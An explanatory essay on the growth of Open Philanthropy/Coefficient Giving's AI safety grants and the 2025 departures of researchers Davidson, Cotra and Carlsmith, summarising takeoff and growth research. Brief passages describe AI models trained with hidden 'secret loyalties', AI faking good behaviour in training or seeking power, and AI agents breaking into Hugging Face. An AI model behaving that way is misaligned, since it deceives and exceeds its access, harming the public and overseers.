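Berger wrote in Coefficient Giving's 2026 letter that he had always been glad his colleagues worked on AI risk, but at first doubted that it was as important or tractable as they thought. For several years he told himself that rapid progress would not necessarily slow down, while "on some level expecting that it probably would". Progress stayed rapid, and by March 2026 he regarded continued fast progress as the default. He was struck by how much better people with short timelines had predicted events than he had.

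Berger has changed his mind only in part. He still considers a profoundly positive outcome the most likely one, and he noted that expecting a trend to continue because it has continued so far is also how financial bubbles form. He has not settled on one theory of how to make AI go well. Coefficient Giving spreads its AI grants over many approaches and prefers work that would be useful in many futures. This is close to what he told Applied Divinity he would do if he had to run Karnofsky's portfolio.

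In 2025, Berger and Oehlsen set out the program's priorities in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*. They wanted to know what AI models can do before millions of people use them, develop safeguards against the worst outcomes, and train more people for the field. They supported strict rules for the greatest dangers but were usually skeptical of regulation aimed at smaller harms. They also wanted safety to stay bipartisan and thought it very important for democracies to keep their lead over authoritarian countries.

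Berger and Oehlsen shared Karnofsky's concern with catastrophe, and still worried most about engineered pandemics, AI-enabled dictatorship and humans losing control of AI. The change was mostly in tone. They presented the AI grants as part of a larger case for scientific progress, arguing that safety makes new technology more useful and more acceptable.

### Why the money grew

FTX's collapse helps explain why Open Philanthropy decided to spend more on global catastrophic risks (GCRs), but not why the big increase came in 2025. Open Philanthropy lifted a pause on new GCR commitments early in 2023, but its grants hardly grew that year because it had more good opportunities than before and too few people to turn them into grants.

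New managers removed part of that obstacle. Technical safety spending more than tripled in Favaloro's first full year, after he built a team, published detailed priorities and shortened the approval process. Someone could have made these ordinary management decisions a year earlier, but they would have achieved less, because researchers had fewer dangerous behaviors to study in the weaker models of the time.

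AI progress probably influenced the program most, because it affected everyone involved. It had shortened Moskovitz's timelines before Berger took over, and it later changed Berger's mind and made technical research a better use of money. Berger's willingness to change his mind also mattered, because a chief executive who stayed skeptical could have held the program back.

The funders' wealth became more important later. In 2023 and 2024 the two portfolios competed for money, and Open Philanthropy directed only $87 million to GiveWell's recommended charities in 2024. By March 2026 Good Ventures was eager to give faster, and nearly every fund had a bigger budget. In July 2026 Coefficient Giving raised that year's allocation to GiveWell's recommendations to $1 billion. The AI program's growth in 2026 therefore did not come from cuts to the health budget.

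Berger was still chief executive when Smith (2026) interviewed him in September for *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. That month Coefficient Giving opened *Project Tailwind*, a call for founders to start ambitious AI safety initiatives. It also launched a $165 million fund to help poorer countries cope with falling health aid (Coefficient Giving, 2026). In 2024 Berger had expected to revisit the split between GHW and GCR before the end of 2026. Both sides are now growing so fast that choosing between them is less painful than it was when he wrote that.

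Much of the new money may come from AI. Stan (2026) reported in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Berger projected AI wealth would add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI sold shares to the public. Anthropic has since done so, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. Funding for malaria nets now also depends partly on AI, because Coefficient Giving has promised future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments to a charity that distributes them (Against Malaria Foundation, *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments*, 2026).

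Stan saw a danger in this for groups that check on AI companies. Redwood Research, which is funded by a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, was one of two outside groups that OpenAI brought in after its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a website for software developers, in July 2026. If AI shares crashed, the money for such work could shrink too. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspected that Moskovitz's own fortune is heavily exposed to AI. If so, a crash could hit the program much as the fall in Meta's shares did in 2022. A commenter on Chen's questions suggested that this might be fine, because safety funding would be worth much less in such a world. That is plausible if share prices fall because AI has stopped improving, but not if a government shuts down Anthropic and its rivals carry on.

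## The AI strategy researchers who left in 2025

Three of Open Philanthropy's best-known researchers left in 2025. Tom Davidson went to Forethought, a small research group in Oxford, Ajeya Cotra went to METR, and Joe Carlsmith went to Anthropic. All three had spent years on AI strategy research, the study of when and how transformative AI may arrive and what to do about it. Karnofsky had been the main champion of that research. There is good evidence that his exit made Cotra's job harder for a while, but very little that it led Davidson or Carlsmith to leave.

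### Why a funder did its own research

Open Philanthropy needed the research to decide how to divide its money. On Davidson's staff page, it described his work on how soon transformative AI might arrive as "an input into how much capital should be allocated" to AI risk relative to other causes. If transformative AI is a century away, most of the money can go to malaria now, but if it is ten years away, a funder has to start training safety researchers at once. The speed of progress also matters, because slow progress would give governments years to react to early warnings, while fast progress would require safeguards to be ready in advance.

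Carlsmith joined full-time at the beginning of 2019, as Open Philanthropy was setting up its worldview investigations team, which he later led. Carlsmith (2025) recalled an early summary of the hypotheses they were checking in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*: "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad." That is, transformative AI might arrive soon, improve quickly, remake the economy and end in catastrophe.

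The team wanted to write reports that let a thoughtful reader who did not trust Open Philanthropy's staff follow the whole argument, then either accept it or show where it went wrong. They modeled the reports on GiveWell's public analysis of malaria nets. They knew most people would never read such long reports, but a skeptic could at least check parts of them.

### Davidson on growth and takeoff

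Davidson studied physics and philosophy at Oxford, taught science at a London school and worked as a data scientist before joining Open Philanthropy in January 2020. In 2021 he published a report on whether AI could cause explosive economic growth, defined as world output growing by more than 30% a year. Open Philanthropy announced the report in the same newsletter as Berger's promotion to co-CEO.

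The argument starts from a feedback loop in very long-run history, in which more people had more ideas, better ideas produced more food, and more food supported more people. By the rough figures Cotra gave 80,000 Hours, annual growth in the leading economies rose from perhaps 0.1% in 3000 BC to about 2% today. The loop ended when higher incomes no longer led families to have more children. AI could restore it if AI systems and robots could do all the work of making more of themselves, because extra output would again lead to more workers.

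Many economists doubt that AI will cause explosive growth. Growth in the richest countries has stayed near 2% for about 150 years, through electricity, television, computers and the internet, so they expect AI at best to keep it there. They also distrust estimates of ancient output. Others reply that the bottlenecks skeptics describe might hold growth below 1,000% a year, but are no reason to expect it to stop at 2%. A funder doesn't have to settle this debate, because even a modest chance of explosive growth would justify spending a good deal to prepare for it.

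Davidson's best-known report is about takeoff speed, or how quickly AI goes from useful to far better than people. He published a draft in January 2023, a month before Karnofsky announced his leave, and the final version that June. His question, as Open Philanthropy published it, was how long AI would take to go from readily doing 20% of cognitive tasks to readily doing 100%, with each task weighted by its economic value in 2020.

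In his "compute-centric" model, AI abilities rise smoothly with the computing power used in training and the quality of the algorithms. He combined the two into one quantity, effective compute. If a new algorithm gets the same result from half the computation, effective compute doubles without any new chips. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Davidson credited Cotra's earlier "biological anchors" report for Open Philanthropy as the inspiration. That report estimated the computing power needed for transformative AI partly by comparison with the human brain.

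Davidson's best guess was that training an AI that can do all cognitive tasks takes 10,000 times as much effective compute as training one that can do a fifth of them. He then simulated how fast developers would achieve that increase, given rising spending, better chips and better algorithms. The simulation includes a feedback loop, because AI that can do some of the tasks can also do some of the research on chips and algorithms.

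The main estimate was about three years from 20% to 100%, with significantly superhuman AI within a year of that. To grow 10,000-fold in three years, effective compute must grow more than twentyfold every year. For example, computing power could grow fivefold and algorithmic efficiency fourfold. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, compared such progress to skiing down Mount Everest, where the slope may be continuous but the trip is still terrifying.

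The weakest number is the estimate of 10,000 for the gap. Nobody could measure the gap in 2023, because no AI could yet do everything at its far end, and a much larger gap would mean a much slower takeoff. The research group Epoch AI had programmed the model and run the simulations. Its *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* let anyone enter different assumptions and see how the answer changed, which was close to what the worldview team had set out to offer.

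### Davidson's move to Forethought

Forethought's biography page, *Tom Davidson*, also lists a job as a research scientist at the UK government's AI Security Institute, but gives no dates for it. Davidson was still at Open Philanthropy in October 2023, according to Journal of Democracy's *Tom Davidson*, and the British government founded the institute the next month. Davidson then co-founded Forethought, which began in mid-2024 and published its first papers in March 2025. Berger counts him among the people who left Open Philanthropy in 2025.

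The most likely explanation is that he worked at the institute at some point between late 2023 and early 2025 while still employed by Open Philanthropy, perhaps on leave. If so, he had begun moving away well before he formally left.

At Forethought he has continued his work on takeoff. For *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), he and two colleagues asked five researchers from leading AI companies to imagine that AI had fully automated their work. Thirty digital copies, each thinking 30 times as fast as a human, would replace each employee, giving the companies 900 times as much research labor. The interviewees thought overall progress might be 2 to 20 times faster, though they were very unsure.

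Progress would speed up much less than labor because researchers test new algorithms with experiments that need many chips and take time to run. AI could design better experiments or smaller ones, but it would still need to run experiments. Five people are a small sample, and the scenario was far from anything they had experienced.

In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson and Daniel Eth used data to compare how fast AI software improves with how fast research effort grows, taking the number of human researchers as a rough measure of effort. The ratio r is the first growth rate divided by the second. Once AI does the research, better software also supplies more research effort. If r is above 1, this added effort outweighs the growing difficulty of finding further improvements, and each doubling of software quality comes sooner than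 the last, while if r is below 1, progress slows.

They found that r is probably above 1. If so, the first AI able to automate its own development might produce far better systems within months, even without more chips. A shortage of computing power for experiments is one of the two main obstacles they examined, and Davidson wrote a separate paper about it.

Davidson's other main subject has been the danger that a few people use AI to seize power. He told 80,000 Hours in April 2025 that dictators have always needed soldiers and officials, who could refuse to obey, and that AI could take over those jobs. He worried most about "secret loyalties", in which the head of an AI company trains a model to serve him while it appears to serve everyone. That model could pass the loyalty on to the AI systems it helped build, including military ones. Forethought published this work, but Carlsmith counts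 it among the products of Open Philanthropy's research team, so Davidson seems to have taken the subject with him to Forethought.

In a 2025 episode of the podcast AXRP, *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson said that Forethought hoped to be a successor to the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford institute that studied humanity's long-run prospects until it closed in April 2024. He wanted to look beyond misaligned AI to questions such as whether AI systems should have rights, who will own the resources of space, and whether people could pay a misaligned AI to cooperate. He did not discuss his reasons for leaving Open Philanthropy.

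### Cotra and the loss of a manager

Cotra gave a much fuller account of her own departure in her interview with 80,000 Hours, recorded in 2025 and published in 2026. She had done research for more than six years before she made her first grant. When FTX collapsed, she helped with emergency funding for people who had lost their grants, and approved about 50 new grants in six weeks.

The experience made Cotra want to run the technical safety grants differently. Earlier decisions had mostly depended on whether an applicant was a good researcher who cared about AI safety. She wanted staff to be able to explain which problem a line of research addressed, why it might succeed, and how success would help prevent an AI takeover. Her critics reasonably replied that working all this out takes months, and that a sensible funder would still be uncertain enough to spread the money around.

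She had taken on the program in late 2023, as Karnofsky was stepping back. He had been her manager, and they had spent much of their time arguing about the substance of her work. She wrote a long memo about her plan and hoped the remaining leaders would argue with her too, but they had less time and knew less about AI. They told her, more or less, that they had doubts but she could try it, and she said she "felt kind of lonely."

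Her main attempt was a narrow call for harder tests of AI agents, which led to $25 million in grants. She was fairly happy with it, but accepted that with less effort per grant she might have funded twice as much work across ten areas. She also blamed herself for some of her troubles, saying that she found it hard to hire people for a plan she had not fully worked out and that her perfectionism made her a difficult manager. In September 2024 she took four months off.

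Cotra came back because Open Philanthropy was choosing a new head for its work on catastrophic risks and she thought she could help that person. She spent most of 2025 working for Oehlsen, studying what past grants had achieved and how the organization's views on AI should shape its strategy. The work went very well. Oehlsen needed her answers and used them, whereas Karnofsky had supervised her like a professor with a research student, interested in her results but not fitting them into a larger project. Cotra realized that she had been lonely for almost her entire time at Open Philanthropy, including the years under Karnofsky.

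She left anyway because she wanted to study fewer questions in more depth. She told Wiblin that if she had graduated in 2022 instead of 2016, she would probably have tried to join an AI safety group from the start. She now works on risk assessment at METR, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *It's Crunch Time*.

She also missed the openness of the early years, when GiveWell published its mistakes and Open Philanthropy hoped to explain even the grants it refused. She understood why this had changed. Donors wanted privacy, and by 2023 Open Philanthropy had political opponents looking for anything embarrassing. But Open Philanthropy had started publishing less long before Karnofsky left, so Berger's leadership cannot be the original cause.

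### Carlsmith and the pull of Anthropic

Carlsmith's best-known reports are about whether AI might seek power and whether it might fake good behavior during training. He left in the autumn of 2025 to help write Claude's constitution, which describes how Anthropic wants its AI model to think and behave. He thought working at Anthropic "might be the best way" for him to help with the transition to advanced AI, but he wasn't sure. After years of writing about AI companies from the outside, he also wanted to see how they worked.

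He took seriously the obvious objection to the new job that the worst dangers probably come from AI that disobeys its instructions, which better instructions would not fix. He also believes that what companies like Anthropic are building has at least a 10% chance of destroying humanity's future. He joined partly because he thinks the world is better off with Anthropic than without it, though he is less certain than he would like.

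Carlsmith had almost nothing but praise for Open Philanthropy. He wrote that it had "many flaws" but was "a truly rare degree of good", and thanked it for leaving him time to write his own philosophical essays. He remembered a dinner with the global health staff, who were deciding on a grant and felt the weight of choosing which children would live. It reminded him that the money spent on his own research was not being spent on saving children.

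Pay was part of the attraction. A commenter asked why someone who would help decide how Claude behaves was comfortable owning Anthropic shares. Carlsmith agreed that the conflict of interest was real, but said the sum was "enough that I don't turn it down casually". As reasons, he mentioned donations, but also his freedom, his family and perhaps having children. He planned to accept the shares for now and keep thinking about the question.

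Another commenter wrote that Anthropic was offering mid-level engineers and researchers about $550,000 a year, and that the fifth-highest salary at Open Philanthropy in 2023 was about $184,000. He withdrew the comparison when someone pointed out that the second figure came from the affiliated nonprofit's tax filing and left out the company that employs many of the staff. The size of the pay gap is therefore unclear, but it is probably large.

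Berger faces the same competition for grantmakers, because some people he tries to recruit think they could do about as much good at an AI company. Coefficient Giving expects to help other safety organizations pay more as well. But higher pay probably would not have kept all three researchers, since Davidson and Cotra went to nonprofits.

### How far Karnofsky's exit explains the departures

Cotra's testimony is the best evidence that Karnofsky's exit mattered. She said that after he left, the demand for deep research "evaporated a little bit at the leadership level". Karnofsky had wanted answers to the top ten objections, and then to the objections to those answers. She thought that different leaders would probably never have built a team for this research, and would have paid outside groups like the Future of Humanity Institute or Forethought instead. Wiblin suggested that the change of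 leadership could have prompted her to look elsewhere. She replied that it had affected her "in both directions", badly at first and then well under Oehlsen.

The timing makes it unlikely that Karnofsky's departure alone explains why these researchers left. If it had been decisive for Cotra, she would have left in 2024, when she was unhappy, rather than after a year of enjoying her work. Carlsmith stayed for more than two years after Karnofsky stepped down as chief executive. Both men ended up at Anthropic, but the reasons Carlsmith gave were about Claude and the company. Davidson helped found Forethought within months of Karnofsky's move to Carnegie, which suggests a link, but the Future of Humanity Institute had closed that same spring, which also left a gap for a new group to fill.

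AI progress probably did more than the change of leadership to draw the researchers away. In 2019 few organizations would pay someone to spend a year studying whether AI might transform the economy. By 2025 METR was measuring how close AI had come to automating AI research, and Anthropic needed a philosopher to help decide how a widely used model should behave. Open Philanthropy had also become convinced that AI risk deserved far more money, so it needed fewer reports on whether to care about AI and more help choosing grants. Much of this would have happened even if Karnofsky had still been in charge.

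### Research after the departures

Berger wrote in Coefficient Giving's March 2026 letter that he was "very sad to lose them", but he thought it a good sign that organizations like Forethought and METR could now host such work. Coefficient Giving can fund some of it, an arrangement Cotra thought a funder without Karnofsky would have chosen from the start. Its advantage is that researchers at an independent group can build on one another's work without having to fit it around grants.

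But Berger also felt a growing need for people who could turn outside research into funding plans. His example was the gap between a good theoretical paper on using AI labor for AI safety and a plan to fund that work. Cotra's interview illustrates this gap. She hoped that once AI could do research, people would put huge numbers of AI systems to work on safety and on defenses against pandemics. A funder who agrees must then ask whether AI companies will sell access to their best models at that point, and at what price. It might buy chips now and rent them out until they are needed, or buy shares in chipmakers so that its wealth rises with the price of computing power. Forethought has no particular reason to work out these details for Coefficient Giving.

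Some research capacity remained. In February 2025 Tanae Rao was a research fellow on a team that set priorities among catastrophic risks, and he said his work mostly supported AI safety grants. The worldview investigations team had apparently become part of that team by then. Zabel's group can also do research on short timelines. In March 2026 Berger called rebuilding an AI research team "a potential priority for this year". He wanted it to inform grantmaking more effectively, which is a narrower job than Carlsmith's team had when it set out to determine whether AI was worth worrying about.
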